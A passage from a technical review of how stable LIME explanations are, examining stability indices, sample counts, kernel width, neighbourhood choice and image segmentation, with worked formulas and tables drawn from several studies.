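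For a small neural network, LIME's scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.96. They tended to be lower on datasets with longer cases (rank correlation −0.66), which Yaacov and colleagues attributed to the larger number of features. For gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, the correlation was only −0.16.

The sets differ a lot in size, though, and larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets that each cover 89% of a case will share about 89% of their events, so the third column below is also a rough chance level for the fourth.

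| Dataset (neural network) | Mean events per case | Share of the case in LIME's set | VSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic fines | 8 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Sepsis, fourth version | 17 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Loan offers accepted (BPIC17) | 48 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Building permits (BPIC15_1) | 42 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Hospital treatment (BPIC11_f2) | 152 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The building-permit and hospital scores are both about what random sets of the same size would give, even though the first is fairly high and the second very low. On all five building-permit datasets, LIME's VSI is within 0.07 of this chance level. On the traffic fines, LIME's agreement is far above chance.

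### Whether the coefficients agree

For runs that select the same features but give them different coefficients, Visani and colleagues added a *Coefficients Stability Index* (CSI), which they calculate as follows:

1. For each feature, take the runs that selected it and estimate the standard error of its coefficient in each run.
2. Form a 95% confidence interval in each run, which is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
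3. For every pair of these intervals, record 1 if they overlap and 0 if they do not. The average is the feature's partial index.
4. Average the partial indices over the features.

The standard errors come from the regression itself. With the sample matrix $Z$, the weight matrix $W$ and the ridge penalty $\lambda$ as before, the estimated covariance of the coefficients is

$$\hat\sigma^2\,(Z^\top W Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top W Z\,(Z^\top W Z + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i e_i^2}{N-p}$$

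where $e_i$ is the error on sample $i$ of the same regression without the penalty. Visani and colleagues would have preferred a formal test of equality. They gave it up because the ridge penalty shrinks each run's coefficients by an amount that depends on the samples drawn, so two runs do not share the same expected value.

Suppose three runs give age the coefficients 0.20, 0.24 and 0.27, each with an interval of ±0.03. The intervals are 0.17 to 0.23, 0.21 to 0.27, and 0.24 to 0.30. Two of the three pairs overlap, so age has a partial index of 2/3. If income is the only other feature and its three intervals all overlap, the CSI is (2/3 + 1)/2 = 0.83, or 83 out of 100.

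Overlap is a lenient criterion. If the intervals have the right width, those from two runs that differ only in their seeds fail to overlap in about 0.6% of pairs, whatever the standard error. Intervals are much wider with 100 samples than with 100,000, but the CSI would be about 99 in both cases. If a coefficient has a limit value of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.08, more than a quarter of all pairs of runs would give it opposite signs, and this would hardly lower the CSI.

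A low CSI mostly means that the intervals are too narrow. The formula counts all $N$ samples as informative, including those with almost no weight. Suppose the surrogate's errors are about equally large at all distances from the input, and the kernel is so narrow that 5,000 samples carry only as much information as 550 equally weighted ones. The intervals are then about three times too narrow, and more than a third of the pairs fail to overlap. So the CSI can detect a kernel that gives most samples almost no weight, but a high value does not show that the coefficients are precise.

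Visani and colleagues tested both indices on 56,311 credit records pooled from several Italian financial institutions, of which about 3% were bad payers. They kept 20 features and trained gradient-boosted trees. They then ran LIME 10 times on one applicant whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer, with seven features per explanation, which gives 45 pairs of runs and a chance level of 35 for the VSI. With one choice of kernel width and ridge penalty, both indices were high, and the explanations rested mainly on the applicant's credit bureau score and on having no months with unpaid instalments in the past year. With a poor choice of these settings, explanations for the same model and applicant differed from run to run. Because both settings changed together, the demonstration does not show which one caused the instability, but it does show that settings affect the amount of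 seed noise as well as the limit explanation. Each check took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

They had cut the data to 20 features because, on a version of the model with 100 features, LIME gave small and almost equal coefficients to nearly all of them. When the coefficients are this close, which features rank highest depends largely on random noise.

### More samples for text classifiers

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested how the number of samples affects LIME explanations. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on each of three text collections. For a selection of documents, they compared a baseline explanation from 5,000 samples with explanations from 1,000 to 7,000 samples. The differences are a form of seed instability, because changing the number of samples doesn't change the limit explanation.

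| Texts | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity to baseline | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled for gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Symptom descriptions with 21 diagnoses | 29 | 84.0% | 84.4% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 70.4% | 67.3% |

Explanations of film reviews were the least stable. With fewer than about 4,000 samples, even a slight change in the number of samples gave a noticeably different explanation. Burger and colleagues conclude that longer texts need more samples, and they criticise earlier work for overstating LIME's instability by using only 500.

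Above that point the similarity levelled off, but this is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks because the baseline is itself one noisy run. The variance of the difference between a run with $n$ samples and the baseline is proportional to 1/n + 1/5,000, so even an explanation with unlimited samples would differ from the baseline by about 40% as much as one with 1,000 samples does. Comparing two independent runs of the same size would avoid this problem. Burger and colleagues did little testing far above 5,000 samples because of the computation required.

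The three percentages probably do not share a scale either. Burger and colleagues use *rank-biased overlap* elsewhere in the paper, and it is likely the similarity score here too. It goes down two ranked lists together, finds the share $A_k$ of features that the two top-$k$ lists have in common, and averages these shares with falling weights:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-q)\sum_{k \ge 1} q^{\,k-1} A_k$$

A small $q$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few places. The value of $q$ was 0.75 for film reviews, 0.49 for symptoms and 0.32 for the short gender-bias sentences. If two lists are identical except that the top two words are swapped, $A_1$ is 0 and every other share is 1, so the score is $q$. This swap therefore gives a similarity of 75% for a film review and 32% for a gender-bias sentence. Changes further down the list lower the score more for the reviews.

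The numbers also belong to a particular implementation, since Burger and colleagues used ELI5's TextExplainer and not the official package.

### Sets, ranks and coefficients from the same runs

Burger and colleagues also reran LIME on unchanged texts. On the film reviews, the set of top five words was fairly stable, but the word ranking was not. Depending on the model, 82% to 83% of the top five words, or about four out of five, stayed in the top five. The Spearman correlation of the ranks, with negative values counted as zero, averaged only 0.66 for DistilBERT, 0.52 for BERT and 0.48 for RoBERTa.

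For a table with few columns the picture is calmer. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and explained 120 predictions with five seeds each. LIME drew 5,000 samples, returned all 12 features and had its quartile ranges switched off, so each coefficient for a numerical column is a slope. In the median comparison between two runs:

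- the top three features were the same;
- the Spearman correlation of the full rankings was 0.944;
- the coefficient for age moved by 0.0022, or about 0.2 percentage points of predicted probability per standard deviation of age.

A correlation of 0.944 indicates slightly more reordering than swapping every neighbouring pair in a ranking of 12 features (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), which gives 0.958. Most of the reordering in Patel's runs must be below the top three. LIME is completely stable in the typical case by the top-three measure, but its coefficients are about seven times noisier than those of KernelSHAP, a related method that also fits a weighted regression. However, KernelSHAP used more model evaluations, with 1,500 feature combinations averaged over 40 background rows, against 5,000 evaluations for LIME.

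Patel also used the reruns to judge whether changing the age data affected LIME's explanations by more than seed noise. He replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a range before the forest received it, in six versions with coarser or finer ranges. LIME's coefficient for age changed in all six, but the change exceeded the difference between two runs on unmodified data in only two versions, both with just three ranges. Patel acknowledges that the comparison is flawed because the modified and unmodified runs shared their random samples, while the reruns did not. A change smaller than the difference between reruns therefore means that the effect is small compared with seed noise, not that it is absent.

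Most other studies report a single measure. *ITL-LIME* (2025) reports a Jaccard index of 0.79 for standard LIME in one setting, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a Kendall's W of 0.889 for images. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs. Zhou, Hooker and Wang's S-LIME paper (2021) also reruns standard LIME on breast-cancer data, and Tan and colleagues' GLIME paper does so on ImageNet photographs. These results can't be directly ranked by stability, because they depend on the measure, the length of the list and the number of available features as well as on LIME's behaviour.

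Some of these measures can be converted into one another. If $m$ runs rank the same features without ties, the average pairwise Spearman correlation is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, where $W$ is Kendall's $W$, so a $W$ of 0.889 from ten runs corresponds to a correlation of 0.877. Measures based on feature sets, ranks and coefficients can't be converted from one kind to another. If a study published the coefficients from every run, readers could calculate whichever measure they need.

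Five or ten runs are usually enough to notice a serious problem. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a score for how well reruns separate the features, and finds that for LIME the score changes little with the number of runs, except on one dataset where five runs made the features look somewhat too distinct. Ten runs can still miss rarer changes. If a feature drops out of the top list in 5% of runs, there is about a 60% chance that all ten runs will include it and the selection will look perfectly stable.

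### Agreement on a wrong answer

Visani and colleagues warn that an explanation can stay the same between runs without being close to the model. A method that returned the same list for every input would score 100 on the VSI. In Patel's runs, the top three features hardly ever changed, but the median R² was 0.545, so the surrogate missed almost half of the variation in the forest's predictions near the input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes linear surrogates as highly stable but too simple, and says that more flexible surrogates are closer to the model but vary more between runs. Choosing between them on stability alone would therefore favor the linear surrogate, even though it matches the model less closely.

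Zhang and colleagues' artificial data show that LIME can repeatedly give a wrong answer. In three of the six regions, the features that the tree uses for its splits dominated the 100 explanations and mostly displaced the features that determine the label inside the region. When Zhang and colleagues cut the standard deviation of the sampling distribution to a tenth for a point in one of these regions, LIME picked up the three local features. The comparison with the local rules is imperfect, since LIME was explaining a forest trained on the data, and the forest may not have learned those rules exactly. But the answer changed because the neighbourhood changed, and more runs at the original setting would not have revealed that.

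The same result casts doubt on their reading of the COMPAS runs. They considered those explanations trustworthy because the runs agreed and the same five features appeared for both defendants. LIME would also produce these results if it were returning the features that matter across the whole dataset, regardless of the defendant.

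## Experiments that vary the kernel width and the neighbourhood

When Zhang and colleagues narrowed LIME's sampling distribution, LIME selected different features. The sampling distribution and the kernel width, which determines each sample's weight, both control how large a neighbourhood around the input LIME uses. Changing either one changes the explanation that LIME converges to as the number of samples grows.

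### One function, several correct slopes

*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) illustrates the effect of the kernel width by running LIME on a polynomial fitted to data generated from $f(x) = x\sin x + 10$. The calculation below, which is not from that paper, uses $f$ itself, for which the limit slopes can be worked out exactly. It takes $x = 2$ as the input and assumes unlimited samples spread evenly along the whole line, no ridge penalty, and weights $\exp(-(x-2)^2/2w^2)$ for a kernel width $w$.

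Under these weights, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance $w^2$. The fitted slope is the covariance of $x$ and $f(x)$ divided by $w^2$. For a normal distribution, integration by parts shows that this covariance equals $w^2$ times the average of the derivative $f'$, so the slope is simply the average of $f'(x) = \sin x + x\cos x$ over the neighbourhood. The two averages are $e^{-w^2/2}\sin 2$ and $e^{-w^2/2}(2\cos 2 - w^2 \sin 2)$, which add up to

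$$\beta(w) = e^{-w^2/2}\left[(1-w^2)\sin 2 + 2\cos 2\right]$$

As $w$ approaches 0, the slope approaches +0.08, the true derivative at $x = 2$. The slope is −0.13 at a width of 0.5 and −0.50 at a width of 1, and its sign changes at a width of about 0.29. The function peaks at about 2.03, just to the right of the input, so it is still rising slightly at the input, but a wider neighbourhood includes more of the descent beyond the peak.

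Each of these slopes is a valid average over a region of a different size, so a user who changes the kernel width is asking about a different region.

In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper found a similar reversal with a random forest trained on simulated data with a wave-shaped relationship. For one input, LIME's slope was −4.5 at a width of 0.08 and averaged +0.64 at a width of 2. How much the width matters depends on the model. When Kopper explained a linear regression with slopes of 4, −3 and 5, all but very small widths gave nearly the same answer. He then simulated a feature with a slope of 5 below a threshold and 0 above it. LIME recovered the right local slope only at widths between about 0.1 and 0.7, and beyond that it returned an average of the two slopes. With three different slopes along one feature, the usable range was narrower.

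LIME explanations of real models also depend on the kernel width. *Regional Explanations* (2026) computed LIME coefficients for a random forest on the German credit data (1,000 loans, 20 features) at two kernel widths and found that the coefficients changed. Since nobody knows the true local importance of these features, the comparison can't show which width was better.

### How local the default is

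The LIME package's default kernel width for tabular data is 0.75√d, where d is the number of columns. This gives 1.06 for two columns and 2.37 for ten. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) argues that a width above 1 cannot be truly local. Tan and colleagues also call LIME's sampling non-local, and their method, GLIME, addresses this by using local sampling distributions.

Switching off the quartile ranges hardly changes the default neighbourhood, which is close to the whole training distribution either way. Suppose each column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an input value $x_0$ and width σ, the weighted samples follow a normal distribution with mean $x_0/(1+\sigma^2)$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. With ten columns and the default width, an input two standard deviations above the mean has a neighbourhood centred only 0.30 above the mean, with a standard deviation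 of 0.92. The neighbourhood is therefore almost the same for every input.

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest on the half-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, and ran LIME at its default kernel width on three points. For each point, they drew the line along which the surrogate predicts a probability of one half. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's own boundary ran in clearly different directions near the three points. For one point, the line sloped upwards while the nearest part of the forest's boundary sloped downwards.

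In *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) tested several kernel widths on a problem with a known structure. The paper is mainly about CLIQUE, a rival method that measures how much a model's error grows when one feature changes. They generated 400 points with three features between −1 and 1, and labelled a point 1 only if both $v_1$ and $v_2$ were above −1/3. When $v_2$ is below that threshold, changing $v_1$ has no effect on the label. LIME with ten bins per feature and otherwise default settings gave $v_1$ about the same importance whether $v_2$ was above or below the threshold. Below it, LIME's average importance for $v_1$ was 0.41 of the largest value, compared with 0.009 for CLIQUE.

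Bladen and colleagues then set the kernel width to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 times the median distance between data points. The smaller widths separated the two regions more clearly. Using fewer bins also reduced the variance a little. They report these results only as plots, so the score of 0.41 applies to LIME near its defaults, and there is no corresponding score for a well-chosen width. They also point out that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing a width when the structure of the data is unknown, as it usually is.

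### Why a very narrow kernel returns zeros

With LIME's usual sampling, the coefficients go to zero when the kernel becomes narrow enough, because the samples then have little total weight and the ridge penalty dominates the regression. This limits how much a narrower kernel can help if wide kernels average over too much.

For a single feature, the penalised slope is the unpenalised slope multiplied by

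$$k = \frac{S}{S+\lambda}, \qquad S = \sum_i \pi_i (x_i - \bar x)^2$$

where $\bar x$ is the weighted mean of the samples. With 5,000 samples spread evenly from 0 to 10, $S$ is about $1253\,w^3$. At a width of 1 the penalty is negligible, but at 0.1 it removes almost half of the slope. The table applies this to $x\sin x + 10$ at $x = 4$, where the true slope is −3.37. The last column assumes that LIME draws the same number of samples from a normal distribution centred on the input, with standard deviation $w$, and weights them equally.

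| Width $w$ | Slope, no penalty | Slope, λ = 1 | R², λ = 1 | Slope, λ = 1, samples drawn near the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.59 | −1.58 | 0.53 | −1.59 |
| 0.5 | −2.81 | −2.79 | 0.94 | −2.81 |
| 0.2 | −3.27 | −2.98 | 0.99 | −3.26 |
| 0.1 | −3.35 | −1.86 | 0.80 | −3.28 |
| 0.05 | −3.37 | −0.46 | 0.25 | −3.12 |
| 0.02 | −3.37 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −2.25 |

R² first rises as the kernel narrows, because the function is closer to a straight line over a shorter range. It then falls sharply, because a surrogate with a slope of nearly zero predicts nearly the same value everywhere. A user who sees only the bottom row might conclude that the feature has no effect, even though an unpenalised regression on the same samples would give almost exactly the true slope.

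With more columns, the coefficients shrink at much larger kernel widths. For an input at the centre of $d$ independent standardised columns, $S$ is $N s^{d+2}$, where $s = \sigma/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. With 5,000 samples and the default penalty, the coefficients fall to half their proper size at a width of about 0.06 with one column and 0.56 with ten.

The 2022 method s-LIME addresses this degeneration by tying the sampling to the kernel width, so that LIME has samples close to the input even when the user asks for a very local explanation. (This method is unrelated to the S-LIME of Zhou, Hooker and Wang, which tests whether more samples are needed.) The last column of the table shows why this kind of remedy works, and its limit. At a width of 0.02, the penalty still removes a third of the slope, because samples so close together have little spread. Visani and colleagues instead remove the penalty.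 They argue that ridge regression is meant for noisy data, while LIME's samples lie exactly on the model's surface.

Removing the penalty still leaves too few samples, though. Kopper fitted 100 LIME models at each width on simulated data and found that the coefficients varied enormously below a width of about 0.1. He then used LIME, with three features per explanation, on a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and counted how often each feature was among the top three at each width. Ideally, a plot of these counts against width has three zones: erratic selections at small widths, a stable local explanation in the middle, and a stable global one at large widths.

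Only some of the days examined had a middle range of kernel widths where the explanations were both stable and local. For one of these days, LIME consistently selected temperature, wind speed and weather situation at widths between 0.5 and 1. For other days, the selections went straight from erratic to global as the width increased. If this is typical of complicated models, then for some inputs there may be no width at which LIME's usual sampling gives an explanation that is both local and stable.

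### Choosing the width by a fidelity target

OptiLIME turns the choice of width into a search. Visani and colleagues start from two expectations. A straight line fits a smooth function better over a shorter stretch, so R² should fall as the width grows. And regression coefficients are less noisy when the data are more spread out, so stability should rise with the width. The user sets a target for R², and OptiLIME looks for the largest width that still meets it, on the assumption that this is also the most stable one. It works as follows:

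1. The user chooses a target $\tilde R^2$, for example 0.9.
2. OptiLIME runs LIME at a number of random widths and records R² for each.
3. It converts each R² into a score, which is R² itself if it is at or below the target, and $2\tilde R^2 - R^2$ if it is above.
4. Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to noisy functions, uses the scores so far to pick the next width to try, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
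5. The width with the highest score is the answer.

The score peaks at the target R². With a target of 0.9, an R² of 0.95 and an R² of 0.85 both score 0.85. The score therefore penalises overshooting and undershooting equally, and the chosen width can give an R² slightly below the target. The search does not measure stability and relies on the assumption that a larger width is more stable.

Visani and colleagues tested this assumption on their toy data, with a degree-5 polynomial standing in for the black box. As the width grew, R² fell and the Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) rose, and smooth monotone curves fitted both well, with average errors of 0.005 for R² and 0.026 for the CSI. With a target of 0.9, 20 random widths and 40 search steps, OptiLIME settled on a width of about 0.3. (Their printed kernel does not square the width. If their code follows the formula, this corresponds to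 0.39 in the package's convention.)

The rise in CSI with kernel width is weaker evidence of greater stability than it appears. The argument about spread-out data depends on the surrogate's errors staying fixed, but for a smooth model they shrink with the square of the width. Without a penalty, the standard error of a coefficient then changes roughly as $w^{1-d/2}$ for $d$ columns. With one column, as in the toy data, a narrower kernel makes the slope less noisy. The CSI can still fall, because a narrow kernel makes its confidence intervals too short. With three or more columns, narrowing the kernel does increase the noise, so the trade-off that OptiLIME assumes does exist.

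R² need not fall steadily as the kernel widens either, because the model's predictions hardly vary close to a peak, which leaves little for a straight line to capture. For $x\sin x + 10$ at $x = 2$, R² is almost zero at a width of 0.29, 0.18 at a width of 1 and 0.23 at a width of 2. It reaches 0.9 only below a width of about 0.014. Requiring an R² of 0.9 there would therefore give an extremely small neighbourhood, and requiring only 0.2 would give a very large one.

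The medical test used NHANES I, a US health survey, with 79 features on 14,407 people. Visani and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees to predict the risk of death over 20 years of follow-up, and explained the predictions for two randomly chosen people with a target of 0.9. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old but by only 0.79 for a 49-year-old. Visani and colleagues read this as a difference between the two people, which is plausible, since the risk of death rises faster at higher ages. But OptiLIME also gave the 49-year-old a narrower kernel, so the two coefficients are averages over neighbourhoods of different sizes. Separating the two effects would require explaining both people at the same width as well. The 49-year-old's explanation had low stability scores even at the most stable width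 that met the target.

The paper calls its R² target of 0.9 "a reasonable level" and offers no further argument for it. The choice of target affects the estimated slope. At $x = 4$ in the toy function, with unlimited evenly spread samples, targets of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 give slopes of about −2.9, −2.6 and −2.3, while the true slope is −3.37. An R² of 0.9 is therefore compatible with a coefficient that is more than a fifth too small in magnitude. OptiLIME replaces an arbitrary width with an arbitrary R², but this is still an improvement, because users learn something about the fit from an R² of 0.9 and very little from a width of 0.3 until they know the scale of the data.

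Kopper suggests almost the opposite rule, taking the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable. He distrusts fidelity as a guide because a surrogate can fit almost perfectly when the kernel covers little more than the input itself. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes the same problem as a trade-off between fidelity and coverage, since a simple surrogate becomes more accurate as the region shrinks but describes less of the model. Both rules still require the user to set a threshold. Later work continues to look for a way to choose the width automatically. *AutoLIME and PWA LIME towards robust explanations of deep dynamical models* tunes the width to balance fidelity against robustness, and BayLIME, a Bayesian version of LIME, aims to make the explanation less sensitive to the width.

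### Moving the neighbourhood to the decision boundary

Laugel and colleagues doubted that any kernel width would be enough, and instead changed where the samples are drawn. Their method, Local Surrogate, generates points in a growing sphere around the input until the classifier assigns one of them to the other class. It then draws samples evenly from a sphere around that point and fits the surrogate to them. The surrogate therefore approximates the part of the decision boundary nearest to the input.

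They compared this with default LIME and with a version whose width they tuned for each dataset. They scored each method by its AUC, which is 1 if the surrogate ranks points of the two classes perfectly and 0.5 if it ranks them at random. They computed the AUC on new points in a small sphere around each input and averaged it over the test set.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Samples near the boundary |
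|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width closed nearly the whole gap on the half-moons but hardly helped on the four real datasets. On the tennis data, the tuned version even scored slightly below the default. The number of columns probably explains the difference, since the half-moons have two and the breast-cancer data have 30. If LIME draws 5,000 samples from 30 independent standardised columns, the sample closest to an input at the centre is typically about three standard deviations away, whatever the kernel width.

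The comparison somewhat favours Local Surrogate, because the score measures how well a surrogate separates the classes, and Local Surrogate learns from class labels while LIME fits probabilities. The size of the test sphere also matters. For the half-moons, the paper's text gives the radius as 0.2 of the largest distance, but the table's caption gives it as 0.05.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) extends the same idea. It generates 150 points close to the input. From each point it runs an adversarial attack, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction, and then runs a second attack from the result to flip the prediction back. This gives a pair of points just on either side of the boundary. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to all the pairs and uses it as the explanation.

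Khadka and colleagues tested four kinds of attack on three neural networks for each of six datasets, with 100 inputs per dataset and ten seeds. The average R² was between 0.83 and 0.91 for the four versions of ABLE and 0.50 for LIME. For one network on a forest-cover dataset with 54 features, the best version of ABLE reached 0.97 and LIME reached 0.03. LIME did better than every version of ABLE on one of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, with 0.95 against at most 0.87.

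These R² values are hard to compare, because Khadka and colleagues scored each baseline on points from its own neighbourhood. LIME has to approximate the model over a large region and ABLE over a small one, so part of the gap comes from LIME's harder task. Laugel and colleagues' use of a common test sphere is fairer in this respect.

To measure stability, Khadka and colleagues added a little noise to the input and compared the top five features before and after. This comparison measures seed instability and sensitivity to the input together. The average Jaccard index was 0.90 to 0.93 for ABLE, 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for GLIME. One dataset, on car evaluation, has only six features, so two top-five lists picked at random would have an average Jaccard index of 0.72.

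ABLE is also less general than LIME. Three of the four attacks need the model's gradients, which a user with only query access doesn't have. The fourth needs only queries, but it had the lowest average R² (0.83) and took about 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME.

### Different neighbourhoods for different questions

One reply to these findings is that LIME's dependence on its settings is not a defect. Kopper himself describes the effect of the kernel width as a property of LIME that is not necessarily a problem. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) go further in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*. They argue that local surrogate methods pursue different objectives and extract different information from the model, so their explanations are generally not comparable.

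Bladen and colleagues' two-threshold rule shows that the reply has merit. If the model has learned the rule exactly, it gives the label 1 to a point with $v_1 = 0.9$ and $v_2 = 0.5$.

- In a very small neighbourhood the prediction is constant, so neither feature matters.
- The nearest boundary is the one where $v_2$ falls below −1/3, so a surrogate fitted there gives all the credit to $v_2$.
- Over the whole data range, the average prediction is two thirds higher when $v_1$ is above its threshold than when it is below, and the same holds for $v_2$, so both features matter equally.

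All three answers are correct with unlimited samples. The first is about slight changes to this point, such as measurement error. The second is about the smallest change that would reverse the decision, which is what a rejected loan applicant probably wants to know. The third is about how the model treats the features in general, which might be more useful to somebody checking it for unwanted influences.

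But the reply works only if the user chose the neighbourhood to fit a question, and users who accept the default have not done so. They will usually read the result as an account of this one prediction, while the default for tables comes closest to the third answer. The kernel width is also an awkward way to express a question, because "What would change if this applicant earned a little more?" does not translate into a width of 0.3 or 2.4. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes locality as a modelling assumption about which perturbations should stand in for nearby alternatives to the input, and such an assumption needs a justification from the application.

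Papers should at least report the kernel width alongside each explanation. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports a kernel width of 0.1 "to preserve locality", ridge regression, and 200 samples with Gaussian noise around the input. But how local an explanation is also depends on the spread of the noise. At this width, with ten columns and noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each, the weights of 200 samples would add up to about 6. With noise of standard deviation 1, they would add up to about 0.00000002, and any ordinary ridge penalty would shrink the coefficients almost to zero.

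Readers therefore also need to know the sampling distribution, the scaling of the columns, the penalty and the distance measure. According to Kopper, choosing Gower distance (a measure for tables that mix numbers and categories) in the July 2019 version of LIME's R package switched the kernel off, so the width had no effect on the explanation.

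## Experiments that change how an image is segmented and masked

Before LIME draws any samples, it needs the image divided into superpixels and a fill for the superpixels it switches off. Both choices affect the limit explanation, even if the user keeps the package's defaults.

### How Quickshift and SLIC form superpixels

Quickshift, the official package's default, treats every pixel as a point in a five-dimensional space, with three coordinates for colour and two for position. It works as follows:

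1. It estimates how densely other pixels surround each pixel in this space.
2. It links each pixel to the nearest pixel with a higher density.
3. It cuts every link longer than a set maximum. Pixels that are still linked form one superpixel.

The number of superpixels Quickshift produces depends on the image and three parameters, so the user can't specify it directly. LIME sets the size of the area for the density estimate to 4, the maximum link length to 200, and the balance between colour and position to 0.2. Garreau and Mardaoui counted an average of about 60 superpixels per image in a set of ImageNet photographs.

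SLIC does let the user choose an approximate number $k$. For an image of $N$ pixels, it places $k$ centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$, so 49 centres on an image of 224 × 224 pixels lie 32 pixels apart. Each pixel then joins the nearby centre with the smallest distance

$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour and $d_s$ the distance in the image. SLIC moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats both steps until the centres settle. A large $m$ gives compact, almost square superpixels, and a small $m$ lets them follow colour edges.

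SLIC starts from a regular grid and needs no random seed. Quickshift uses a seed, and the LIME package draws a new one for each explanation by default, so experiments on seed instability have to hold it constant. Tan and colleagues used the same segmentation seed in all their runs and varied only the sampling seed, so any difference between runs had to come from the sampling.

Explanations are harder to compare across segmentations than across reruns on the same segmentation. Superpixel 12 in one segmentation has no counterpart in another, so rank correlations and overlaps of feature lists are undefined. Researchers have to compare the highlighted pixels, or score each explanation separately and compare the scores.

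### A shape that crosses superpixel borders

Garreau and Mardaoui derived the limit explanation of a greyscale shape detector, a model simple enough that the effect of segmentation can be calculated exactly. The detector returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the image contains the shape, the shape crosses $p$ superpixels, and masked superpixels are filled with black, the detector returns 1 only for samples that keep all $p$ superpixels.

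At large kernel widths, a superpixel's coefficient is twice the gap between the average prediction when it is visible and the overall average. All $p$ superpixels are visible in a fraction $1/2^p$ of the samples. Among the samples that keep one particular superpixel of the $p$, the fraction is $1/2^{p-1}$. Each of the $p$ superpixels therefore gets the coefficient

$$\beta_j = 2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

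and all the others get 0. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel has a coefficient of 1. If a different segmentation cuts the shape in two, both parts get 0.5, although the model and the image are the same and the number of samples is unlimited. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit with 1,000 samples, and the coefficients agreed with the theory.

A cut near the edge of the shape has the same effect as one near the middle. If a single pixel of the shape falls into a neighbouring superpixel, the main superpixel's value drops from 1 to 0.5, and the neighbour also gets 0.5, even though it is almost entirely background.

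Garreau and Mardaoui say the importance is divided evenly among the superpixels, but for more than two superpixels the total also shrinks. The surrogate also fits worse, because a linear formula cannot express the condition that all the superpixels are present at once. For $p$ superpixels, R² is $p/(2^p-1)$. The table shows the consequences, with the sampling noise calculated for 1,000 equally weighted samples.

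| Superpixels crossed | Coefficient of each | Sum | R² | Coefficient ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no noise |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 16 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2 |

With eight superpixels, only about four samples in 1,000 show the complete shape, so the estimate depends on which other superpixels are visible in those four. A finer segmentation therefore changes the explanation LIME converges to and increases the number of samples needed to reach it.

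Segmentation can reverse a ranking here, as it can for a linear model. Suppose a model adds 0.7 to its score for shape A and 0.3 for shape B, and B lies inside one superpixel. If A also lies inside one superpixel, A ranks first, with 0.7 to B's 0.3. If A crosses three superpixels, each of them gets 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, and the superpixel containing B ranks first.

The detector is an extreme case because it fails as soon as one pixel is missing. A trained classifier usually still recognises a dog with a covered paw, so splitting an object will normally do less harm. The size of the difference depends on the classifier and has to be measured in experiments with trained networks.

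### Four segmentation methods on blood cells

In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) tried several segmentation methods on one medical classifier. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to tell whether a blood cell contains malaria parasites, and it reached 96% accuracy on test images. They then chose 100 images of infected cells with a single visible sign of infection, marked that area by hand, and ran LIME on the 85 images that the network classified correctly. They scored each explanation by the Jaccard index between the marked area and LIME's top superpixel.

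Besides Quickshift and SLIC, they used Felzenszwalb's method and compact watershed. Felzenszwalb's method merges neighbouring pixels as long as the differences inside a region stay small compared with those at its border, which gives regions of very uneven size. Compact watershed treats the image's edges as ridges in a landscape, floods the landscape from a set of starting points, and keeps the resulting regions compact.

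| Segmentation | Mean Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.52 | 0.21 |
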